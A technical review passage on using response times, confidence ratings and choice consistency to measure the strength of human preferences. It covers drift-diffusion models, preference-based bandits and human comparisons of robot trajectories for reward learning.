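When everyone gives the same answer to a question, their response times might still reveal who had the stronger preference. Konovalov and Krajbich tested this with another 61 people, first asking each of them whether they would accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. A person who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains is indifferent, since 12/7.5 = 1.6. Most people weigh losses more heavily than that, and 44 of the 61 refused.

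Those who refused quickly tended to dislike losses most. The rank correlation between their response time on this one question and the estimate of their loss aversion from all 30 choices was 0.43. Among the 17 who accepted, the fast ones tended to dislike losses least, with a correlation of 0.41, but the group is so small that this could be chance. A correlation of about 0.4 is useful when only one question is available, though ranking people by response time would still put many pairs in the wrong order.

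With more questions, it is possible to estimate a person's preferences without seeing any of their choices:

1. Take the slowest tenth of the person's answers.
2. For each of those questions, calculate the α (or the equivalent for losses or sharing) at which someone would be indifferent.
3. Average these values.

If someone's slowest answers were to questions with indifference points of 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, the estimate of α would be 0.02. The method uses only the slowest answers because they come mostly from choices between options of nearly equal utility, while quick answers can occur at any utility difference.

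The resulting estimates correlated with the estimates from choices at 0.71 for delay, 0.64 for losses, 0.44 for unequal division when the person had less than the stranger, and 0.56 when the person had more. Estimates from a random tenth of the answers were no use. Fitting a drift-diffusion model to all the response times did slightly worse for unequal division and clearly worse for delay and losses, at least when the researchers assumed that everyone was equally cautious.

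The method needs questions with a wide range of indifference points, because its estimates fall within that range even for someone more impatient than any question allows for. Averaging also pulls estimates toward the middle of the range. Konovalov and Krajbich caution that these choices took only one to three seconds on average, so the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions.

### Choosing one lottery and pricing the other higher

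Economists use "preference reversal" for a different inconsistency, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Shubatt and Yang's participants did this when they chose the safer of two lotteries but valued the riskier one more. This inconsistency is between a choice and a price rather than between two choices, so "conflict" is a clearer word for it here.

Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, report that in most experiments, 40% to 80% of choices of the safer lottery conflict with the prices the person put on the two lotteries, compared with 5% to 30% of choices of the long shot (a small chance of a large prize). They attribute this to noisy prices and a tendency to overprice long shots, perhaps because people naming a sum of money think mainly of the large prize. When two lotteries are close in utility, even a small pricing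 error puts them in the wrong order. People also choose slowly between close options, so choices that conflict with prices should be slow, even if the mistake was in the price.

To test this, they had 141 students price 40 lotteries, choose between them in pairs, and then price them again. Students who chose the safer lottery took longer when their prices favored the long shot, whether they had stated those prices before or after choosing. After adjustment for other differences between the pairs, choices of the safer lottery that conflicted with the student's prices took about 8% to 12% longer in three analyses and 2% longer in a fourth. Conflicting choices of the long shot were also slower under one method of paying students for their prices, but not reliably slower under the other.

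In a second experiment with 215 people, some participants ranked the lotteries by how much they would like to play them, without thinking about prices. Conflicts over the safer lottery became rare, as one would expect if overpricing caused most of them. The remaining conflicting choices were still slow, which suggests that the delay comes from closeness in utility rather than overpricing.

In the same experiment, two groups faced identical choices, but the median choice took 9.6 seconds in the group that ranked lotteries without prices and 13.4 seconds in the group that priced them. That difference of about 40% is much larger than the 8% to 12% associated with conflict in the first experiment. Comparing response times between groups could therefore easily give the wrong idea of which group found its choices harder.

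### Asking people how sure they are

In *Confidence in value-based choice*, De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 20 hungry people while they chose between snacks. After each choice, participants moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was the right one for them. They saw every pair twice, with the left and right positions swapped, and at the end they bid up to £3 for each snack.

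Participants were more confident when their bids for the two snacks were further apart, but the difference in bids explained only about 18% of the variation in their confidence. When confident, they also chose faster and took the snack with the higher bid more often. They reversed 14.7% of their choices, which is toward the low end of what lottery experiments find. On a scale from 0 to 500, their initial confidence averaged 211 for choices they later reversed and 340 for choices they repeated. Low confidence still predicted reversals after adjustment for the difference in bids.

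De Martino and colleagues explain these results with a race model. Each option has a running total of evidence, and the person picks the option whose total reaches a threshold first. Confidence is the gap between the two totals at that moment. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the chocolate reaches it first. The person is confident if the crackers are at 3, but less confident if they are at 9, and in that case might choose the crackers next time. A longer decision gives the losing total more time to catch up, so slow choices tend to come with low confidence.

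Random noise in the race probably isn't the full explanation. For 19 of the 20 participants, how confident they were when choosing from a pair on one occasion was related to how confident they were on the other, even after adjusting for the bids. Some pairs were evidently harder on both occasions than expected from the bids.

Folke and colleagues (2016) also found that low confidence predicted changes of mind. Their study measured the value of each snack by what people would pay for it in an auction, according to Zylberberg and colleagues. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* reports a later food-choice experiment in which confidence rose with the difference in value and fell with response time. People were also less confident when they looked back and forth between the snacks more often.

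*Intertemporal choice reflects value comparison rather than self-control* (Bulley, Lempert and colleagues, 2022) found much the same for money. Its 117 participants chose between money now and more money later, rated their confidence, and afterwards stated what each delayed amount was worth to them today. They were less confident when the two options were close in value and when they had taken longer to choose. Each relationship held after adjustment for the other, so confidence doesn't depend on response time alone. Participants were also more likely to change their minds about choices made with low confidence.

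Confidence may also influence reversals directly. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes a perceptual experiment that made people slightly more confident without making them more accurate or changing their response times. Those whose confidence rose most became less likely to change their minds (correlation −0.69). If this also applies to preferences, some people will repeat an answer because they felt sure of it the first time, not because one option was much better.

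### When people misjudge their own consistency

Confidence is useful only to the extent that people know how noisy their choices are. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021) tested this by having 33 people rate foods twice, without telling them in advance about the second round. The gap between the two ratings shows how much a person's valuation of a food varies. Participants then chose between pairs of these foods and rated their confidence.

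When a person's ratings of the two foods had varied more, they chose the food with the higher average rating less often, but they were no less confident. People were more confident when choosing between two foods they liked a lot, but no more likely to pick the one they had rated higher. Brus and colleagues compared choices with ratings instead of repeating pairs, so this is evidence about errors and only indirectly about reversals. Still, someone whose valuations vary a lot should reverse more often, and these results suggest that such a person may not realize this.

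### Choosing between the two signals

Researchers can record response time without asking anything extra, but a confidence rating requires another question, which can take longer to answer than the choice itself. De Martino and colleagues allowed 3.5 seconds for the confidence slider, more than they allowed for choosing a snack. Some people also give the same confidence rating every time. Bulley and colleagues excluded 15 of their original 160 participants for answering "absolutely certain" to every question.

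It is less clear whether response time or confidence predicts reversals better. Konovalov and Krajbich didn't ask about confidence, and De Martino and colleagues adjusted for the difference in bids but not for response time, so neither study shows how much confidence would add to a prediction that already uses response time. Combining the two signals is most useful when they are likely to fail for different reasons.

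A careless person answers quickly, which makes a near-tie look like a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, with a drift rate of 1, lowering the boundary from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 seconds but raises the reversal rate from 21% to 39%. So across people who differ in caution, faster answers can be reversed more often. Confidence ratings may help, because people sometimes notice their mistakes. In Brus and colleagues' experiment, when people chose the food they had rated lower, they were less confident when the ratings differed more. But someone who chooses carelessly may also use the confidence slider carelessly, so repeating a few questions is a safer check.

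Long questions cause the opposite problem, because reading time can make an easy choice look hard. An annotator who reads for a long time and then immediately sees that one response is wrong would probably give the same answer again, and could say so if asked. Confidence also depends on more than the difference in utility. Bulley and colleagues' participants were less confident about rewards that were further in the future, even after adjustment for response time and the difference in value, perhaps because distant rewards are harder to imagine.

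Someone can also answer quickly and confidently and still choose differently next time. The person may value the options differently from day to day without realizing it, as Brus and colleagues' results suggest, or may have felt sure only because both options were attractive. Their preference may also have changed with their mood, in which case nothing about the first answer would have predicted the reversal.

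## Recovering utility differences from response times

Suppose two people both choose chocolate over crackers, one after 5 seconds and the other after 10. Their choices are identical, so only the times could show whose preference is stronger. It is reasonable to infer that the faster person has the stronger preference only under several assumptions:

- Both people answer faster when the utility difference is larger.
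- They are equally cautious.
- They have the same non-decision time, so the slower person didn't simply take longer to recognize the snacks or press the key.
- Neither of them leaned toward chocolate before looking at the options.
- They have the same amount of noise, because choices and times depend on utility only relative to noise.
- The gap isn't just luck.

Caution can affect response time as much as strength of preference does. In the drift-diffusion model, someone who prefers chocolate, with a drift rate of 1 and a boundary of 5, takes 5 seconds on average to choose. Halving the drift rate (a weaker preference) raises the average to 9.9 seconds, and doubling the boundary (more caution) raises it to 10. In all three cases the person chooses chocolate more than 99% of the time, so the choices don't reveal whether a slow person is careful or has a weaker preference.

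Chance also matters a lot when each person answers only once. If two people both have a boundary of 1 but drift rates of 2 and 1, the one with the stronger preference answers first only 66% of the time. Response times averaged over many choices are more reliable.

People infer the strength of one another's preferences from response times. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) found in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times* that observers thought a person liked the chosen item more if the person had chosen it quickly. Observers also used someone's earlier choices and response times to predict what that person would choose from a new pair, and took into account whether the person was careful or careless. These results show that people find hesitation informative, but they don't show how accurate people's inferences are.

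### Finding the preferred option without assuming a shape for the noise

*Time Will Tell*, by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, shows that we can't infer that someone prefers chocolate to crackers from the fact that they choose it 60% of the time, unless we make an assumption about the noise. The paper defines the preferred option as the one with the higher utility on average, and the choice frequency doesn't show how far ahead chocolate is when it wins or how far behind it is when it loses.

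In one example, someone chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a 5% chance of winning 20. Their attitude to risk changes from moment to moment, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. Its advantage in utility is never more than 0.83 when they take it, while the lottery's advantage can be as large as 2.31 when they choose that instead. On average, the lottery is worth slightly more to them, even though they usually turn it down.

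Response times can rule out lopsided noise of this kind. Suppose a person chooses between *x* and *y* many times and picks *x* with probability *p*. Let $F_x(t)$ be the share of their *x* choices that they make within *t* seconds, and $F_y(t)$ the same for *y*. The condition is

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \qquad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

If it holds, *x* is worth at least as much to the person as *y*. If the left side is also strictly smaller at some *t*, *x* is worth more.

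In other words, whatever deadline we pick, the person must have chosen *x* at least as often as *y* by then. Suppose they choose chocolate 60 times and crackers 40 times. If 12 of the chocolate choices and 10 of the cracker choices took less than a second, the condition holds at one second. If the numbers were 12 and 16, it would fail, and we couldn't conclude that the person prefers chocolate.

The proof assumes that the utility difference varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person answers faster when it is larger in either direction. We don't need to know how much faster, as long as the same rule applies to both options. Each deadline then corresponds to a certain size of utility difference, and the answers before it come from occasions when the difference was at least that large. If *x* leads at every deadline, then differences of at least any given size favor *x* at least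 as often as *y*, so the average difference can't favor *y*.

In the lottery example, the fastest choices would all be for the lottery. The condition therefore fails for the sure payment, even though the person chooses it more often. It also fails for the lottery, which the person chooses only 40% of the time, so the test gives no conclusion rather than a wrong one.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option always passes the test if the noise is symmetric, or if the person follows a drift-diffusion model with a constant or falling boundary and an unbiased starting point. The test is therefore not too strict for data from these standard models. A constant non-decision time doesn't change this, because it delays both answers equally. But a biased starting point can let an option pass without being better. If two options are tied but the evidence always starts halfway toward one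 of them, the person chooses that option more often and more quickly, so it passes.

### What symmetric noise adds

Noise is symmetric if it is as likely to raise the utility difference by a given amount as to lower it by that amount. In that case, a person prefers the option they choose more often, so we don't need response times to identify it. But we can then use response times to rank two options that the person has never compared.

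Suppose someone chooses chocolate over crackers 80% of the time and chocolate over pretzels 60% of the time. The lower percentage for pretzels could mean that they are closer to chocolate in value, and therefore better than crackers, or only that choices between chocolate and pretzels are noisier. To find out which, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look at the fastest $(1-p)/p$ of the chocolate choices in each pair, where *p* is the chance of choosing chocolate. This is the fastest quarter when the alternative is crackers and the fastest two thirds when it is pretzels. If the slowest choice in that group takes 1.4 seconds for crackers and 0.9 seconds for pretzels, chocolate's advantage in value is larger over pretzels than over crackers. The lower percentage for pretzels is then due to noise, and the person prefers crackers to pretzels.

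This works because symmetric noise pushes the utility difference above twice its average as often as it pushes it below zero. The person picks crackers over chocolate on the 20% of occasions when the difference is below zero, so the difference must be more than twice its average on another 20%. Those occasions produce the fastest quarter of the person's chocolate choices (20 of every 80). The cutoff is the response time when the difference is exactly twice its average, so a longer cutoff means a smaller average difference. The same reasoning wouldn't justify comparing mean or median times.

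If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, choices and response times together predict exactly how often the person would choose crackers over pretzels. All these results require the full distribution of response times for each pair, and so many repeated choices. A specific model such as the drift-diffusion model makes stronger assumptions but can be used with much less data.

### Dividing choices by decision times

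Code each choice as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, so that the mean choice is the difference between the chances of the two answers. In the drift-diffusion model, as in the earlier derivation of the mean decision time, the boundary *a* times that difference equals the drift rate *v* times the mean decision time. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

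For example, if someone chooses chocolate nine times and crackers once, and the ten decisions take 8 seconds in total, the estimate is (9 − 1)/8 = 1. The calculation uses only the sum of the choices (+1 for chocolate, −1 for crackers) and the total time.

The choice probabilities depend on the product *av*, and Echenique and colleagues point out that combining them with the ratio reveals both *a* and *v*. Suppose two people each pick the better option 88% of the time, so *av* = 1 for both, but one takes 0.76 seconds on average and the other takes 3.05. The ratio is 1 for the first person, which gives *v* = 1 and *a* = 1. It is 0.25 for the second, which gives *v* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, so the second person has a weaker preference but is more careful.

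### Why time helps most when the choices are all the same

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online shop that shows a customer one product after another. Customers skip nearly everything, so the skips reveal little about which products they dislike most. But a customer may skip one product immediately and another only after some thought, which suggests that they came closer to buying the second.

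The last column of the table is calculated from the drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1. It shows how many answers without decision times it takes to estimate the preference as precisely as one answer with its time, when there are many answers in total.

| *v* | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time (seconds) | Untimed answers needed to match one timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
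| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Suppose we want to know whether someone's drift rate is 2 or 3, and we have 20 of their choices. They will probably choose the same option all 20 times in either case, so the choices hardly help. The mean decision time should be about 0.48 seconds if the drift rate is 2 and 0.33 if it is 3. With 20 choices, the standard error of the mean is 0.07 seconds or less, so the times give us a reasonable chance of telling the two apart.

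Near a tie, choices are more informative than response times. Over 20 trials, increasing the drift rate from 0 to 0.5 raises the expected number of choices of the better option from 10 to about 15. The expected mean response time falls only from 1.00 to 0.92 seconds, with a standard error of nearly 0.2 seconds, so response times are almost useless for telling the two drift rates apart.

### Results with simulated times

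The 2024 bandit study was, as far as its researchers knew, the first to use response times in a **preference-based bandit**, an algorithm that chooses which pair to show a person next, learns from each answer and eventually selects the option it estimates to be best. The researchers limited the person's time rather than the number of questions. They assumed that the utility of an option is a weighted sum of its features, such as a person's ratings of the foods in it. To estimate the weights, they calculated the ratio of choices to decision times for each pair and fitted a linear regression to the ratios. They assumed that the boundary is constant and that the non-decision time is constant and known.

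Under these assumptions, the researchers proved that the estimated weights approach the true ones, up to the factor *a*, as the number of answers to each pair grows. Finding the best option doesn't require knowing *a*, because dividing every utility by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

The researchers tested the method using three datasets of real choices and response times. In one, 42 people each answered between 60 and 200 questions about gambles over foods, and in another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed reference snack. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person, and the algorithm learned only from choices and times that these models generated. In all three datasets, the algorithm picked the wrong option less often when it used response times than when it used choices alone. Another algorithm, which used only choices and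 concentrated on near-ties, did worse than both, partly because near-ties use up more of the time limit.

The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the result is good evidence that the method works when people behave as the model says, but not that real people behave that way.

Sawarni and colleagues adapted the idea to the usual setting in AI development, where each pair may appear only once and the reward model is a neural network. With one answer per pair, there is no mean decision time to divide by. Developers could train a second model to predict the mean time for each pair, but any error in that prediction would carry over to the estimated preference. Suppose the mean choice for some kind of pair is 0.8 and the mean time is 2 seconds, so the correct ratio is 0.4. If the second model predicts 1.6 seconds, the estimate is 0.5.

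Their method corrects for this with a rough first estimate of the preference, which can come from choices alone. For each answer, it subtracts the predicted time from the recorded time, multiplies the difference by the rough estimate, and subtracts the result from the choice. If the rough estimate in the example is 0.45, the average correction is (2 − 1.6) × 0.45 = 0.18, and the new estimate is (0.8 − 0.18)/1.6 ≈ 0.39. The remaining error is small because it depends on the product of the errors in the rough estimate and the predicted time. If both are estimated well enough, the final estimate improves with more data about as fast as if the true mean times were known.

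Sawarni and colleagues also proved that, for reward models that are weighted sums of features, the error variance grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if one uses choices alone, but much more slowly if one also uses response times. The last column of the table shows the same effect. Their guarantees assume that everyone shares one reward function and that the non-decision time is known.

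In one of their tests, they generated 2,000 comparisons from a randomly constructed neural network, with several boundaries. At a boundary of 1.5, the mean squared error of the estimated rewards was 18.4 with choices alone, 12.3 with the simple method of using times and 9.8 with the correction. The value lost by picking the option with the higher estimated reward improved less, falling from 0.381 with choices alone to 0.315 with the simple method and 0.312 with the correction. The correction therefore estimated rewards better than the simple method did, but the resulting choices were hardly any better.

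Sawarni and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences between AI-generated images. They kept the dataset's images but simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, taking scores from an existing model, PickScore, as the true preferences. Their method again did better than using choices alone. For the same reason as in the bandit study, this doesn't show how well the method would work with real annotators' response times.

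### Results with human times

Echenique and colleagues did fit their model directly to human response times. Their method looks for a function *g* of the two options that minimizes the average of

$$\frac{t\,g^2}{2} - z\,g$$

where *z* is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and *t* is the response time. For a single pair, the best value of *g* is the mean choice divided by the mean time. The method therefore applies to any model of choice that gives a formula for this ratio, not only the drift-diffusion model. If drift is a weighted sum of the options' features, the expected squared error in the estimated drift falls in proportion to one over the number of answers.

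They applied it to 100 people who had each made about 141 choices between a smaller amount of money now and $10 later. For each person, they fitted the model to the first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The predictions were wrong 6.3% of the time when the model was fitted to both choices and response times, and 7.5% of the time when it was fitted to choices alone. A different model, in which the first option to reach a threshold is chosen, was wrong 12.2% of the time, even though it also used response times.

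The version with response times made about one more correct prediction for every two people than the version with choices alone. This is a modest improvement, but choices alone were already 92.5% accurate, which left little room for a larger one. The two versions also used different loss functions, so response times may not account for the whole gain. Response times had a clearer effect on the conclusions about patience. Almost 90% of people appeared more patient when the researchers included response times.

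Echenique and colleagues also report that about 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the model were right, we should expect only about 80%, so the real times were evidently less spread out than the model implies. One possible reason is that the model has no non-decision time, so all of the response time counts as deliberation.

Konovalov and Krajbich also used human response times, but they made their estimates from each person's slowest tenth of answers and left out the choices. Their estimates therefore don't show how much response times add to choice data.

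### When the assumptions fail

The ratio requires decision time, but researchers record response time. If the boundary is 1 and they forget to subtract 0.3 seconds of non-decision time, a drift rate of 2 appears to be 1.23, and one of 0.5 appears to be 0.38. The error is proportionally larger for the strong preference because the person spends less time deciding, so it is worst for easy pairs, where response times would otherwise be most useful.

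The ranking of the pairs doesn't change if the leftover non-decision time is the same for all of them. This probably explains why the bandit algorithm did about as well with full response times as with decision times, since it only had to find the best option. But the ranking can change if non-decision time depends on the pair. Suppose a pair with a drift rate of 2 takes a second longer to read than a pair with a drift rate of 1. If we ignore the extra reading time, the estimates are 0.65 and 1, so the stronger preference looks weaker. This is the main reason to test the method on annotators' logged times before relying on it for text.

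Sawarni and colleagues argue that their correction makes the estimate insensitive to small errors in non-decision time. This seems wrong when the error affects the recorded times. The correction uses the gap between the recorded and the predicted time. If both are 0.1 seconds too long, the gap doesn't change, so the correction doesn't remove the error. The estimate is then the mean choice divided by a mean time that is 0.1 seconds too long. At a drift rate of 2 and a boundary of 1, this makes the estimate 17% too low. The correction does protect against errors in the predicted time when the recorded times are right.

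Differences in caution cause another problem, because the ratio gives *v*/*a*, not *v*. In the bandit study, the estimated boundaries of people choosing between food gambles ranged from 0.7 to 2.5. If two people at the ends of that range had the same drift rate, the hastier one's preference would seem about three and a half times as strong. A reward model trained on both people's answers would partly treat differences in caution as differences in strength of preference. Estimating each person's boundary would help but requires enough answers from each person.

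The boundary may also fall while a person decides, as the food-choice data suggest it does for most people. The ratio then estimates the drift rate divided by the boundary's typical height when the person answers, which is lower for harder pairs because they take longer. Suppose an easy pair has a drift rate of 2 and people usually answer when the boundary is at 0.8, while a hard pair has a drift rate of 0.5 and people usually answer at 0.4. The estimates are about 2.5 and 1.25, so a fourfold difference in drift looks twofold. The estimates still rank the pairs correctly, but they understate how much stronger the preference is in the easy pair.

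The ratio also changes if the drift rate for a pair varies between occasions. If the drift rate is 0 on half the occasions and 2 on the other half, with a boundary of 1, the ratio is 0.65, while the average drift rate is 1. Slow decisions contribute more to the total time, so the ratio gives more weight to the occasions when the person found the choice hard.

Variation in the starting point is less of a problem. Echenique and colleagues prove that the ratio remains exactly *v*/*a* if the evidence starts at random points that average to zero. A constant bias does change the ratio. If two options are tied and the evidence always starts halfway toward the one on the left, the ratio is 0.67 instead of 0. But if the researchers randomly swap the options between left and right, the bias favors each option equally often and the ratio averages zero.

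## Noise in human comparisons of robot trajectories

People who train a robot through comparisons usually watch two short videos of its motions, which roboticists call trajectories. For example, a robot arm might carry a drink quickly over a pan in one video and slowly behind it in the other. As in the bandit study, most systems assume that **reward**, the roboticists' word for utility, is a weighted sum of features, such as speed, height and distance to the pan. They learn the weights from the person's answers.

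Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely at first. Under one set, the logistic formula gives an 88% chance that the person picks motion A, and under the other a 12% chance. If the person picks A, the probability of the first set rises from 50% to 88%. A mistaken choice would move the estimate just as far in the wrong direction. Some studies learn the weights from as few as six answers, so one or two mistakes can affect the estimate a lot.

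### Four measures of difficulty

User studies measure how hard these questions are in four main ways:

- **Rated ease.** People say how strongly they agree that the choice was easy.
- **Reports that the options look the same.** People say whether they can tell the two motions apart.
- **Agreement with a reference reward.** Researchers check whether people pick the motion that scores higher under a reward function that they wrote or estimated separately.
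- **Response time.** This includes the time people spend watching.

Of these, only agreement with a reference reward can show how errors depend on utility difference, because the reference reward determines both the right answer for each pair and the size of the difference. Researchers would have to report agreement separately for small and large differences, and the reference reward would have to match what the person wants. Rated ease is closer to the confidence ratings in the snack experiments. It shows that a choice felt hard, but not that the person would choose differently next time.

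People can't always tell two motions apart as easily as they can tell pretzels from crackers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Two motions can also look very different but be equally good, or look almost the same but differ a lot in reward. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), one of the 12 people interviewed after comparing videos of a robot moving cans had missed a minor collision between a can and the table. The table lists what we should expect in each case.

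| Pair | Sees a difference | Finds the choice easy | Gives the same answer next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at 24.9 or 25.1 mph | No | No | About half the time |
| Fast route over the pan or slow route behind it, equally good | Yes | No | About half the time |
| Nearly identical motions, one with a collision | Only if they notice the collision | Only if they notice it | Usually, if they notice it both times |
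| One motion delivers the drink, the other spills it | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |

If someone says two robot motions look the same, that is poor evidence that the motions are equally good. People who miss a collision in one of them may answer almost at random, even though the difference matters a great deal to them.

### Choosing questions that people find easy

Much of the evidence on difficulty comes from research on which pair to show next. **Volume removal** picks the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. **Information gain** picks the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. This expected reduction equals the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty about it that would remain if the weights were known.

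Volume removal and information gain can disagree about near-ties. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and the person could be asked about either a pair of identical motions or the pair from the earlier example. With the identical motions, the person picks A half the time under either set of weights. With the other pair, they pick A 88% of the time under one set and 12% under the other. Averaged over the two sets, A and B are equally likely answers for both pairs, so volume removal gives both pairs the highest possible score. The information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the identical motions and 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits for the other pair.

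*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants compared simulated motions of a car and of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 compared motions of a real robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. With these questions, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, though this difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations.

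This shows that people notice when a system asks about near-identical motions. It is weaker evidence about consistency, because the ratings compare two methods rather than pairs with small and large utility differences. Bıyık and colleagues also counted wrong answers and found more with volume removal, but the answers came from simulated users who followed a logistic formula, which guarantees that result.

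They also modeled an "About Equal" answer. If δ is the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive, the chance of picking A is

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (R_A - R_B)}}$$

where the *R*s are the two rewards. The chance of picking B has the same form, and the rest is the chance of "About Equal". With δ = 1, people give that answer 46% of the time when the rewards are equal. With a gap of 2, they pick the better motion 73% of the time, the worse one 5% of the time and "About Equal" 22% of the time. Without the option, they would pick the worse motion 12% of the time. The option therefore removes many errors, at least in the model. But the model uses only the reward gap, so it can't distinguish motions that look the same from motions that look different but are equally good.

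Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also found in *CRED* that people prefer some ways of generating questions to others. Their method samples several sets of weights that fit the answers so far and plans a route for each. It also varies the surroundings, such as the terrain, to find the most informative pair of routes. Twenty-five people compared routes for a robot arm above a table and for a delivery robot in a street network. For each task, they answered six questions with each of three methods. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as to avoid asphalt roads or electronics on the table.

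| Source of the routes | Median ease (1–7) | Median workload | Median correlation with instructed reward, table | Median correlation, streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 6.0 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random surroundings | 4.5 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Current best guess of the weights | 5.0 | 2.33 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant, except for the comparison with random routes on accuracy in the table task. The researchers told people what to prefer, so they had a known reward to compare with the one the system learned. The correlations between the two don't measure how often people made errors, because they also depend on how informative the questions were. Even with simulated users, the best-guess method stopped improving at an accuracy of about 60% because it ran out of informative questions. The instructions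 also left some tradeoffs open. In the researchers' reward function, asphalt counts 2.5 times as much as grass, but a participant who had heard only that asphalt is bad and grass may waste energy could reasonably weigh them differently.

### Telling people what to look at

A question can also become easier without any change to the motions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people train a simulated arm that carries a mug of coffee. Participants had four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. In half the conditions, the system named the one feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked people to focus on it. Participants rated these questions easier and reported a lower workload. The system also learned a better reward from their answers.

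The instruction may have made people more consistent because they noticed the relevant difference more often, or because they were answering a different question. Suppose motion A stays further from the laptop, which is worth 3 to the person, but tilts the mug, which is worth −3. If their noise is 1, the two motions tie overall, but someone who considers only the laptop has *d* = 3 and picks A 95% of the time. Merker and colleagues model the effect this way, leaving the other features out of the choice formula. Under this second explanation, the instruction makes people more consistent by removing the tradeoff, much as Shubatt and Yang's results on tradeoffs would suggest.

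It also removes information about how people make that tradeoff. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit of naming that feature peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed the problem too. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. Participants found the questions easier in the conditions with explanations, but didn't reliably rank those conditions higher.

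### Agreement with a reference reward

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human answers with a known reward on a larger scale. They recruited 2,033 people to judge videos of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair and could also answer that the motions were equally good or that they couldn't tell. For each pair, the researchers compared the most common answer with a computed label, which always favored the motion that scored higher under the task's hand-written reward function.

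In the first round, people judged the same 200 pairs of mostly unstructured movements for all three tasks. After the researchers removed 27 pairs that people couldn't judge, the human and computed labels agreed on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. The videos were the same for each task, so visual similarity between the motions can't explain these differences. Two motions may be nearly tied as running but not as walking, or people's idea of running may differ from the one in the reward function.

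Some of the mismatches weren't human errors. After the first round, figures trained on the human labels did better than figures trained on the computed ones, even when the researchers scored them with the reference reward. On a scale where 1 matches training on that reward directly, figures trained on human labels scored 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for those trained on computed labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the human labels did better because they included ties. A tie marks two motions as about equally good, whereas a computed label marks one as better however small the gap is.

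Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. But matches with the reference reward fell sharply after the first round for standing and running, and fell in the last two rounds for walking. By the end of training, results were also worse with human labels than with computed ones, most clearly for standing (0.61 against 0.96).

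Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide the figure once its motions are close to the target. Near-ties in the later pairs would explain this, but they should also have made people agree less with one another. It seems at least as likely that people shared an idea of how the figure should stand, and that this idea differed from the reward function. The researchers report matches by task and round, not by reward gap, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

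They also tested whether to discard pairs on which people disagreed. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running. A random 100 pairs gave 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01, and the 100 with the least agreement gave 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87. Training on only the low-agreement pairs gave the worst results on all three tasks, but training on only the high-agreement pairs was still worse than random selection for standing and walking.

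A small pilot by Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, comes closer to measuring how consistency depends on the reward gap, the difference in reward between two options. They estimated what a few people wanted from a self-driving car, then asked them to compare pairs of motions in new environments. They used the answers to estimate a rationality coefficient, which multiplies the reward gap in the logistic formula, so a higher coefficient means fewer errors at the same gap. The coefficient was 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 when people also had to say which feature mattered most. At a reward gap of 0.5, these coefficients predict that people pick the better motion 69% and 94% of the time.

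Most participants believed the extra question made them think more carefully, and it may have. But Basu and colleagues point out that the pairs were also different. When a question about features would follow, their method picked motions that differed in only a few features, and such pairs have fewer tradeoffs. The coefficients also come from fitting a logistic curve whose shape was assumed, not tested. Still, the pilot suggests that using a single noise level for all robot comparisons could be very inaccurate.

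### Asking how much better one motion is

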